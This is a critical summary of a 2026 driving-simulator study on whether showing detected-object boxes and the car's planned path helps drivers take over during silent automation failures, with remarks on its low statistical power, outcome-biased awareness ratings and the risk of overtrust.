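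*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 48 people in a driving simulator. Each driver saw either coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, both, or neither. Each driver met six silent failures. In three, the hazard was visible from the start, and in the other three it was hidden at first, like a pedestrian behind a parked car. During a failure, the box around the hazard was missing, the planned path ran through the hazard, or both.

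Drivers took over in time in about 85% of the events. The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether or how early they took over. Visibility mattered much more. Drivers took over about 1.1 seconds earlier when the hazard was visible from the start, and about 0.6 seconds later at night than during the day.

The experiment had only 12 drivers for each type of display, so it could have missed a useful benefit. Wang and colleagues calculated that it had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They also cite an earlier study in which showing the planned path on the windscreen did improve takeovers in silent failures.

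The displays had a clearer effect on drivers' ratings. Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their awareness of the situation about 0.6 points higher than drivers with no display did (the average rating was 5.2). They also rated it higher than drivers who saw both the boxes and the path did, perhaps because the combined display was too cluttered.

Wang and colleagues argue that the displays improved takeovers indirectly, by making drivers more aware of the situation. In their statistical model, all three displays were associated with higher awareness, which was associated with more successful takeovers. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew the outcome. Someone who has just avoided a pedestrian may feel more aware than someone who has just hit one, so the success could have raised the rating.

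Drivers who saw the planned path also rated their trust in the car about 16 points higher than drivers with no display, and those who saw both the path and the boxes rated it about 21 points higher. The average rating was 46. Drivers gave these ratings after events in which the car failed to respond to a hazard, so greater trust isn't obviously an improvement, because a driver who trusts the car more may look less often for a missing box.

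Drivers might also make more needless takeovers if a display marks objects unreliably. Wang and colleagues recorded takeovers outside the six events as errors, but their main analysis covers only the success and timing of takeovers during the failures. It therefore can't show whether the displays helped drivers tell necessary takeovers from needless ones.
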